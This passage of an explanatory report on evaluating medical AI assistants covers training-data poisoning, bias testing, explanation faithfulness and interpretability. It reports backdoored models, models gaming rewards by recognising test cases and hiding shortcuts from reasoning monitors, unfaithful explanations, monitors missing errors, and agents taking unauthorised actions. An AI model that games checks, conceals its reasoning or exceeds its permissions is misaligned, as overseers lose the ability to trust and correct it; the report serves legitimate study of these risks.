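The result does not show that 250 web pages could change the dose a model gives for a common drug. Presumably little else in the training data contained the activating phrase, whereas a false dose would compete with all the pages that give the correct one. Anthropic also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training.

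### Defences against false training text

Standard filters give little protection against planted comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 5.5% of web pages with planted comments would survive filtering, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments.

Alber and colleagues checked the model's answers, rather than its training data, against a *knowledge graph*, a database of established medical relationships. This method caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The reported F1 score of 85.7% implies that about 80% of the flagged content was harmful, though this share would fall if harmful content were rarer than in the test.

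More training can help, depending on the text. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) taught models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, then continued training on text that did not mention the affected countries. After this training, the number of prompts that produced the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

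Training a model on the correct facts after it has learned false ones can fix its direct answers without making it useful for decisions. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which a simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions about whether the capital is in a given group of four. In one set of experiments, the models were first trained on data in which false statements had replaced the true ones. After further training on the correct facts, they favoured the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the program picked it only 10.8% of the time, slightly less than chance. The program picked the right capital 88.4% of the time when it used models that had received the same extra training but had never seen the false statements.

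This is an extreme case, since false statements on the web usually appear alongside true ones. When Tian and Rizoiu added false statements without removing the true ones, the program was right 82.7% of the time after correction and did not differ consistently from models that had seen only true statements. Still, if a vendor corrects a wrong dose through further training, the hospital should both ask for the dose directly and test calculations that use it.

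Searching a model's answers for a known false figure can also miss the effects of false training data. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The models reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

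### Training on model-written text

A growing share of training data comes from other models, because developers generate it deliberately and people publish model-written text on the web. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The models got worse with each generation, an effect the researchers call *model collapse*, in which rare content tends to disappear first.

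Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare drug interaction, and each generation of a model is trained on 1,000 documents sampled from the previous generation's output. The chance that a sample contains no mention of the interaction is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Once a sample omits the interaction, later generations can't recover it from the sampled text.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse depends on throwing the original data away. They analysed a simple statistical model, linear regression, in which each generation adds some error. If E is the first generation's error, then after n generations:

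error when new data replace old = E × n

error when new data join old ≤ E × π²/6, or about 1.64 × E

After ten generations, the error is ten times as large if developers replace the old data each time, but at most 1.64 times as large if they keep all of it. Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern. Shumailov and colleagues had also found only minor deterioration when they kept 10% of the original text.

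Added text can still be false even when the original data is kept. The model-written collections in the sampling audit contained more factual errors than real text. Hohensinner and colleagues also warn that training on another model's output adds a second layer of unknown sources.

A hospital could create the same loop on a small scale. If its AI assistant writes a wrong weight into a patient's record and later retrieves that note, the error may look like independent evidence. Labelling model-written notes and keeping the original measurements would make the mistake easier to trace.

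### Documents retrieved at the time of use

Retrieval lets a hospital choose documents that it can check. The main problem is then keeping them current. Each document needs an issue date, a review date and a note of what it replaces, and staff have to remove old versions from the search index as well as from the hospital's website. Otherwise the software may rank an old guideline above the new one because its wording is closer to the question.

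Retracted papers are another problem, because copies made before the retraction carry no warning. *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism in 1998, and did not fully retract it until 2010. RAND lists citation counts among the possible signs of a trustworthy source, but a retracted paper keeps its citations. Hospitals can check their documents against a public list such as the Retraction Watch database, and need to repeat the check regularly because a paper may be retracted years after they add it.

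If the assistant searches the open web, the hospital no longer controls what it finds. In 2020, Amazon opened an inquiry after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading websites. Ferentinos and colleagues describe *data voids*, subjects with so little published material that a misleading site can become the leading source. People can deliberately fill these voids with false material, which can then reach a model through training or live search. Information about rarely used drugs could be vulnerable for this reason. Ferentinos and colleagues recommend looking for several authoritative sources, but this helps only if the sources are independent and have not, for example, all copied the same press release.

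Some developers screen retrieved documents for signs of tampering before the model receives them. Published filters have near-perfect scores, but *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tested ten filters and found that their success depended on how researchers had built the test documents. When the planted documents lacked one telltale feature, the filters could still rank them as more suspicious than genuine ones, but the filters' thresholds no longer separated the two reliably.

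### What a buyer can verify

Most buyers of commercial models can't inspect the training data. Hohensinner and colleagues attribute this to developers' commercial interests. Even where the law requires a summary of the data, the summary won't show whether a particular withdrawn table is included. The checks a buyer can make depend on what the developer releases.

| The buyer has | The buyer can | The buyer still can't tell |
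|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | Search for withdrawn doses and trace the wording of answers | Which documents caused an answer |
| Weights only | Scan the model for hidden behaviour | What text the model learned from |
| Access to the finished model | Test its answers | What it learned from, or how it behaves on inputs that nobody tried |

For buyers who have a model's weights, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 deliberately poisoned models for testing backdoor detection methods. The tests realistically assume that the checker has no training data and no clean model for comparison, but they also assume that the checker knows what kind of harmful behaviour to look for. A hospital buying a scanning tool could ask the vendor how the tool performs on these models.

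A hospital that has access only to the finished model can still test it for outdated knowledge. The hospital could list drugs whose recommended dose has changed, ask about each one with retrieval switched off, and count how often the model gives the old dose. This test would probably not reveal a backdoor, because nobody at the hospital would know the phrase that activates it. The hospital can also ask the vendor for the training data's cutoff date, what kinds of sources the data include, and whether the vendor will announce changes. Unless an independent auditor has seen the data, the hospital has to trust the vendor's answers.

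## Do the errors fall evenly on different groups of people?

Suppose the dosing assistant is wrong in 2% of all cases but in 10% of cases where the patient needs an interpreter, and these cases make up 5% of the total. Of its 20 errors in 1,000 cases, 5 affect the 50 patients who need an interpreter and 15 affect the other 950, a rate of 1.6%. A hospital that tolerates a 2% error rate would be exposing patients who need an interpreter to five times that rate. Because the group is small, its errors have little effect on the overall rate. Even if the assistant made no errors with these patients, the overall rate would fall only to 1.5%.

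A test with 1,000 cases would probably reveal the gap, but not measure its size precisely. If errors fell at random, there would be about a 0.3% chance of five or more of the 20 falling in such a small group. But five errors in 50 cases give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%, so the group's true error rate could be slightly above the average or eleven times the average. If a test of 1,000 cases from this group alone found 100 errors, the interval would narrow to about 8% to 12%. Error rates are even harder to measure in narrower groups. If one in 20 of these patients also had kidney failure, the original test would include only two or three of them.

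*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a well-known example from outside medicine. Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that classified faces as male or female. It misclassified less than 1% of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

### What counts as fair

One measure of fairness is *equal error rates*. A system that flags patients who need urgent care meets this measure if, in every group, it misses the same share of urgent patients and wrongly flags the same share of non-urgent patients. The dosing assistant meets it if the share of wrong answers is the same for every group.

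Another is *equal calibration*. If the system gives some patients a 30% chance of needing intensive care, about 30% of those in each group should turn out to need it. Otherwise a doctor would have a reason to treat the same score differently in patients from different groups.

The third, *counterfactual fairness*, requires the answer to stay the same when only the patient's described identity changes. Nobody can observe the same patient as both a man and a woman, but *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that researchers can test a language model directly by changing one word in a case description and asking again. Most studies of medical models use this test because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Without the right answer, though, the test can't show which of two different answers is wrong, and a model that gives everyone the same wrong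 dose would pass.

### Why no system can satisfy every measure

The conflict between these measures became widely known through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both claims were correct, and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that such conflicts are usually unavoidable.

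A score that predicts whether people have a condition could be held to three fairness requirements. The score must be calibrated within each group. The average score among people who have the condition must be the same in both groups, and so must the average among people who don't have it. A scoring method can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the condition is equally common in both groups. It can approximately meet them only if it comes close to one of these two exceptions.

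Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no predictions. If p is the share of a group that needs urgent care, v is the share of flags that are correct and m is the share of urgent patients that the system misses, then:

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

The formula follows from counting flags. Correct flags make up p × (1 − m) of the group, and there are (1 − v)/v false flags for each correct one. Multiplying these gives false flags as a share of the group, and dividing the result by 1 − p, the share of patients who don't need urgent care, gives the false alarm rate. If v and m are the same for two groups but p differs, their false alarm rates must differ, unless the system makes no false alarms or no correct flags.

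| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Need urgent care | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 40/800 = 5.0% | 20/900 = 2.2% |

To lower the older patients' false alarm rate to 2.2%, the hospital would have to miss more of their emergencies or make flags for them more reliable than flags for younger patients.

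The result applies equally to human decision-makers, but it doesn't make every gap unavoidable. The system in the table misses the same share of emergencies in both groups, so a vendor whose product misses 10% in one group and 30% in another can't attribute the difference to the theorem. A hospital can choose which measure matters most, and in an emergency department that will often be the share of emergencies missed. The theorem also matters little for questions with a known answer, so a dosing assistant can have the same 2% error rate for every group.

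### What happens when the described identity changes

In the largest early experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and more often advised no further tests for those described as low-income.

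An earlier version, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), used 500 cases and reports how much each model's recommendations changed with the patient's description. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment when the patient was described as homeless than when the case gave no such details. Decisions about urgency changed much less, with only two of the nine models showing significant differences, of about 3%. All of these models are now outdated.

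Later studies found both large and negligible effects. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews took 9,346 cases based on real emergency records, changed the patient's gender and first name, and asked five models to score the urgency of both versions. The score changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. Nemotron's changes went in both directions almost equally, but DeepSeek-V3.1 was 2.15 times as likely to underrate the female version's urgency as the male version's. Yet DeepSeek's scores were almost equally well calibrated for men and women, with a gap of 0.013, so a calibration test alone would not have revealed the problem.

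*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026), by the same researchers, found almost no differences when it varied the patient's race and sex across 17 models in 24 configurations. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences in estimated pain were statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The few differences that were significant within a single model all favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on offered Black men an opioid about 10 percentage points more often than White men.

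This is good evidence that these models don't rate pain differently by race or sex in short, tidy cases, but weaker evidence about treatment. The expert answer was always to offer an opioid, and nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered one to the White man at least 95% of the time, which left little room for a difference to appear. The proprietary models were also small, inexpensive ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

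Studies of medical images found small effects too. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) gave 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with different descriptions of the patient. All three models changed some recommendations, but the average shifts were below 6% of one step on the rating scales. The study didn't measure whether the recommendations were correct.

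*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* measured the accuracy of three models, including GPT-5, on 286 cases. It found ten significant differences between groups with basic prompts, and none when the models were asked to reason step by step. In *EQUITRIAGE*, however, the same technique increased the number of changed scores for four of the five models and reduced agreement with human triage for all five. A hospital therefore can't assume that a prompt that reduces bias in one task will reduce it in another.

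### Separating bias from random variation

A model may give different answers to the same patient description. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran identical cases repeatedly through six models and found that between 2.5% and 23.7% of pairs of answers disagreed. Researchers who ignore this random variation could mistake it for bias.

It could also miss real bias, because a difference between groups barely changes how often answers flip:

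expected flip rate = average disagreement on repeated questions + (difference in probability)²

Suppose a model recommends an opioid to a man 60% of the time and to a woman with the same symptoms 50% of the time. Two answers about the man will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and two about the woman 50% of the time, for an average of 49%. An answer about the man and one about the woman will disagree 50% of the time. A ten-point difference in treatment therefore raises the disagreement rate by only one point.

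Counting the changes in each direction makes the difference much easier to see. In 1,000 pairs, only the man would be offered an opioid in about 300, and only the woman in about 200. Even this count can miss bias that favours men in some cases and women in others.

The words used to signal identity can also create false results. In the pain study, one model, Gemma 3 12B, rated White men's pain slightly lower than every other group's when names were the only clue to identity. Nearly all of the gap came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. With the other name, Todd Walsh, as the comparison, the gap fell from 0.13 points to 0.01. If the study had used only Greg Baker, it might have reported bias against White men.

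### Language, dialect and speech

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) varied patients' language, among other details. Describing the patient as an English speaker shifted one model's urgency score in 6.25% of cases, and describing them as a non-English speaker or needing an interpreter shifted it in 5.40%. The similar figures suggest that the model was reacting to the added detail more than to the language. Young and Matthews also describe a 2026 study by Jarrett and colleagues that checked triage decisions against what happened to the patients. Mentions of homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but mentions of race, language or insurance did not.

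These studies changed how a case described the patient's language, so they don't show how accurate a model is when a patient types in Portuguese or a relative translates badly. Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models made racist decisions about people based on dialect alone, so a test that changes only the stated race could miss this bias.

Transcribing speech adds another source of error. If a hospital's transcription software writes "fifty" for "fifteen" more often with some accents, patients with those accents will get more wrong doses, even if the language model treats every group's text alike. Finding this fault requires recordings of people who speak in different ways.

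### When a difference is medically right

Doctors should sometimes treat groups differently. A woman with abdominal pain, unlike a man, may need a pregnancy test before a scan. A hospital may have good reason to admit a homeless patient with a condition that other patients could recover from at home. A test that counted every such difference as bias would give better scores to models that ignore relevant information.

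Researchers can deal with this by deciding in advance which differences are justified. *EQUITRIAGE* excluded pregnancy-related cases and did not swap the patient's gender in 22 others where the condition was linked to sex. Bellibatlu and colleagues listed the clinically defensible differences for each combination of patient characteristic and decision. Their software can also restrict the comparison to pairs in which both answers fall within a range a clinician considers acceptable, which separates unequal treatment from mistakes. They have not yet published results from this part of the method.

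Past medical records do not reliably show which differences between groups are justified. Men with anorexia have historically gone undiagnosed more often than women, so a model that learned from those records could be too slow to suggest the diagnosis in a man. One widely used American algorithm, which was not a language model, underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used the cost of their care as a proxy for illness. A calibration test based on costs would have missed this. *EQUITRIAGE* measured DeepSeek's small calibration gap against hospital admissions, which may have a similar problem. If doctors admit women too rarely, a model could match their decisions and still be unfair.

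Removing identity details from the prompt avoids some of these judgements. When Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender, Gemini-3-Flash's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to its random variation of 0.4%, and its agreement with human triage fell only slightly. But a dosing assistant often needs a patient's age and sometimes their sex, so a hospital can't always remove these details safely.

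### Do bias tests predict unequal treatment?

None of these studies followed patients whose care a language model had influenced, so they can't show whether a model that does well on a bias test will treat people equally in use. Test scores may not carry over for several reasons.

Results depend on how the test conveys a patient's identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that measured differences between groups changed in size and direction when researchers used a different cue for the same group. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found stronger bias with very explicit cues than with subtler ones. Tests often state a patient's race outright, while real notes may convey it only through a name, an address or a staff member's remark.

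Real notes can also carry the bias of the person who wrote them. Young and Matthews cite a 2026 study by Jen-tse Huang and colleagues in which one sentence of stigmatising language pushed models towards less aggressive treatment. A model could pass every identity test and still recommend worse care for some patients because staff describe them less sympathetically.

Recommendations also depend on which model is used and how it is run. In the pain study, they varied far more between models than between patients. Depending on the model, the White man was recommended the high opioid dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses. The same version of Gemma 3 recommended it about 25 percentage points more often when the researchers ran it through an outside provider instead of on their own computer. That change didn't alter the differences between groups, but it shows that test results for one installation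 may not hold for another.

A poor score on a bias test is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but doing well on one is only weak evidence that the model is safe for every group. A hospital could learn more by checking a sample of the assistant's real answers against patients' full records, with extra cases from small groups. For patients who need an interpreter, the check should start from what they originally said, because an answer based on a mistranslation would otherwise look correct.

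## Can a model's stated reasons or its internal workings serve as evidence?

When the dosing assistant recommends 50 mg, a pharmacist can ask it why. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. A developer can also study the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) calls the study of these numbers *mechanistic interpretability* and explanations of single outputs *local explainability*. Unlike test scores, either the model's stated reasons or its internal workings could in principle give an assessor a reason to expect it to behave well on questions that nobody has tried.

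### An explanation can convince without being faithful

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what produced the answer. Suppose the assistant recommends a reduced dose and cites the patient's poor kidney function, but would have recommended the full dose if the nurse hadn't typed "50 mg?" at the end of the question. The explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out the nurse's suggestion, even if the dose is right and every statement about the kidneys is true.

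"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", Anthropic's March 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives a simple example of a model's explanation not matching its internal workings. The model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated the sum and the other worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described the method that schools teach, adding the units and carrying the one.

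Readers can't reliably tell from a model's explanation whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) warns that the orderly, logical style of reasoning models makes their false statements more believable. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of commercial models on medical questions, doctors rated some models' explanations above others, while lay people rated them all about equally good, but neither group could see what had produced the answers.

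### Testing faithfulness with a planted hint

Researchers can test faithfulness if they control one of the causes of an answer. The usual method is to plant a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
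4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested two models, both now old, with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the answers it switched, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and found 10,276 switched answers. The rates ran from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict its rate. The kind of hint mattered a great deal, and so did the method of grading:

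| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A hidden label gives this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
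| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the hint that a professor favours a particular answer. The second method counted any reasoning that contained a phrase such as "the professor believes", whereas in the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The models apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often presented the answer as the result of independent reasoning. This hint is also the most likely to occur in a hospital, where a nurse might add that the consultant thinks the dose is 50 mg.

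Hint tests from different studies are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. Some switches to the hinted option may also be due to chance, since a model that changes its answer at random will sometimes pick it. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

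The faithfulness rate also doesn't measure how often hints change a model's answer. Qwen3.5-27B has a much better rate than Seed-1.6-Flash (68.3% against 39.7%), but it switched to the hinted option more often (44.6% of cases against 22.4%). Multiplying each model's switch rate by the share of switches where it didn't acknowledge the hint gives about 14% for both, so a nurse would get an answer changed by an unacknowledged hint about equally often from either model.

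The nurse may also not see the full reasoning, because many products show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning that the vendor has edited. A rougher keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test measures the wrong thing. A model's computation involves a huge number of small steps, and any readable account has to leave most of them out, so reasoning that omits the professor may be incomplete without being false.

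One study applied the hint test to three small models, and the test classed at least 80% of the switched answers as unfaithful. The researchers then replaced the reasoning that had failed with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting the share reached 60%, so the reasoning must have contributed to those answers. A third test made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. For one of the models, it classed as faithful at least half of the cases it could assess.

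They also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the model was leaving the hint out for brevity. But repetition barely helped when the hint was a hidden label or a visual mark.

Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss written reasoning. It is less reassuring for a hospital, because a nurse reads one explanation, not 16. If every attempt had the same chance of mentioning the hint, a 90% chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would require only a 13% chance in each. An explanation that leaves out the consultant's remark will mislead the nurse about why the assistant recommended the dose, whatever researchers call the omission.

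### Which steps affect the answer?

Another way to test faithfulness is to delete the reasoning one step at a time and see whether the answer changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Afolabi and colleagues did this on medical multiple-choice questions. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed, and removals improved the answer about as often as they worsened it.

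The other 90% may still have been useful. If two steps both mention the patient's kidney failure, deleting either one may change nothing, although deleting both would. The questions may also have been easy enough for the models to answer without any written reasoning.

That second possibility could explain why, in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical decision support, correct answers often depended less on the stated reasons than incorrect ones did. Assessors therefore can't treat high accuracy as a sign that explanations are faithful. They also can't rely on automatic measures of faithfulness to find the dangerous cases, because *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that detection based on such measures fails on the questions that models get wrong.

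### How training can hide the evidence

Even if a model's written reasoning is informative today, further training can make it less so. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the work. For instance, a model asked to write a program may write one that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. Models often mention such shortcuts in their reasoning, which lets developers find them, but developers may then be tempted to penalise models for mentioning them.

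Google estimated the effect by analysing a small training run in which the scoring had covered the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, wording associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

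If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the number grew in line with the signs of shortcuts in its solutions, the number it did not mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. A safety team that tracked only mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning would have seen what looked like a large improvement. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the scorer, mentions stayed roughly constant, so scoring the reasoning probably caused the drop. This was one small run, however, and no production model came out of it.

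Anthropic has accidentally scored the written reasoning of production models during training. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that a technical error exposed the written reasoning to grading in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes and also affected two earlier models. Redwood estimates that checking 100 random examples would probably have revealed the error. At a rate of 8%, the chance of finding at least one affected example is above 99.9%. An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it.

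Nobody has shown how much these errors changed Anthropic's models. Redwood Research suspects that other parts of the training did more to reduce what the models write down. But a buyer who reads harmless reasoning from such a model has less reason to conclude that the model left nothing harmful out.

Some models may also have less need for written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the model's reasoning is much harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* attributes the change to a new technique that improved the model's performance. Press reports, which OpenAI has not fully confirmed,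 describe a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model does more of its work before writing anything.

### A monitor has to recognise the problem

Davies and Bearman set out five conditions that must hold before a model's written reasoning can work as a safeguard. The model must need to write its reasoning down, people must be able to read it, and it must match the model's computation. A person or system monitoring the text must also catch harmful behaviour, and must catch it better than by watching the model's actions alone. Davies and Bearman checked the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that no company reported on all five conditions, though each condition was covered by at least one.

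When the conditions hold, the benefit can be large. OpenAI believes that monitoring its agents' reasoning would probably have caught their unauthorised activity in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, but the monitoring was not switched on.

A monitor can fail even when it has all the relevant information. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a panel of three language models grade DeepSeek-14B's analyses of computer code for security flaws. The panel was given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Its grades matched the human grades 42% of the time, whereas grading every analysis as correct would have matched 53%. Across three models, the panel identified only 4 of 34 wrong analyses.

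In one of them, the model's argument was that a null character, which marks the end of a piece of text, would make a program copy more text than it had room for. This is wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text both stop at that character. All three judges accepted the argument. A dosing explanation with a similar flaw, such as a correct formula applied to the wrong kind of body weight, could also get past an automatic monitor.

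### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability avoids relying on what the model writes about itself. The work usually has three stages.

**Finding features.** A *feature* is a pattern in a model's activations, the internal numbers that probes also read, that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a drug name or a request for a quantity. Each number comes from a unit called a *neuron*. On the standard view, individual neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated concepts, so researchers look for patterns across many neurons instead. They commonly find features by training a second, simpler network to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of patterns:

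h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here h is the list of activations, each d is a pattern and each f is its strength. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero, so a handful of patterns has to account for each word. Researchers then read the passages where a pattern is strongest and label it. The labels are interpretations, and the rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly.

**Tracing circuits.** A *circuit* is a set of features that together produce a behaviour. For a given question, researchers estimate how much each active feature adds to or subtracts from each later one. This is roughly the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between the two. They discard the small contributions and draw the rest as a diagram that leads from the question to the answer.

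The diagram is a hypothesis, which researchers test by switching a feature off or forcing it on and checking whether the output changes as predicted. They need a comparison, because almost any interference can change an answer. When Li and colleagues removed a pattern linked to identifying security flaws, 15 of 59 verdicts changed. Removing random patterns changed 5 to 11 verdicts, so the effect specific to the security pattern was much smaller than 15.

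Anthropic's 2025 study used these methods to explain one cause of hallucination. By default, Claude 3.5 Haiku has a group of active features that lead it to reply "I can't answer". When a question contains a well-known name, other features suppress that group and the model answers. The model named basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers forced the "known name" features on for Batkin, the model replied that he played chess.

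The circuit misfires when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact it needs. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that other people had written. The familiar name suppressed the refusal, and the model then produced a likely-sounding title. This fits HalluHard's finding that models abstain more often on invented things than on obscure real ones. For the dosing assistant, the riskiest drugs might be those that appear often in the news but are seldom mentioned with a dose.

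Anthropic reported that the method satisfactorily explained the model's behaviour for only about a quarter of the questions tried, and that understanding a circuit took hours even for short prompts. In a separate case study, Li and colleagues used seven kinds of analysis to look for a compact mechanism that made models defer to authority, but did not find one. A mechanism may still exist but be too spread out for these methods to isolate.

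### Should high-stakes uses have only interpretable models?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that developers should stop trying to explain opaque models used for high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can understand directly, such as small decision trees and short lists of rules. She argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model has to be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it.

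Rudin also disputed the claim that interpretable models must be less accurate. Simple models often do as well as complex ones on data in tables with meaningful columns. Rudin's main example was COMPAS, the rearrest prediction tool in the fairness dispute. Three short rules based on age, sex and number of earlier offences predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, whose formula is secret.

The philosopher Alex London replied in the same year that medicine has never required this kind of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they rely on trials to show that a drug is safe and effective. On this view, assessors should demand careful evidence of how well an opaque model performs in its intended use. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues similarly warned in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods can give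 false reassurance about individual decisions, and they recommended rigorous validation instead.

Whether tested performance is enough depends on the test. Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015 how a readable model, built to predict which pneumonia patients would die, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the prediction to send such patients home could have killed some of them. A more accurate neural network built for the same task had probably learned the same pattern, which would have improved its score on a test using past records. A trial in actual use could have exposed the fault, but only by putting patients at risk, whereas someone who could read the model could see the fault beforehand.

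Rudin's rule is hard to apply to language models as stated, because the evidence that simple models match complex ones comes mostly from tabular data, and no short list of rules can summarise a patient's notes. But the rule can still apply to parts of a system. A hospital could use the language model only to extract the drug, the patient's weight and the kidney function from the nurse's question. The system would then show these values to the nurse for confirmation and look up the dose in a fixed table, every line of which a pharmacist can check. The language model could still extract the wrong weight, but the nurse would see the number on the screen and could compare it with the patient.

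### What an assessor can do with this evidence

A model's stated reason gives people claims to check, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. If the assistant's explanation of a dose lists the child's weight as 44 kilograms, a nurse who can see that the child is much smaller may notice the mistake.
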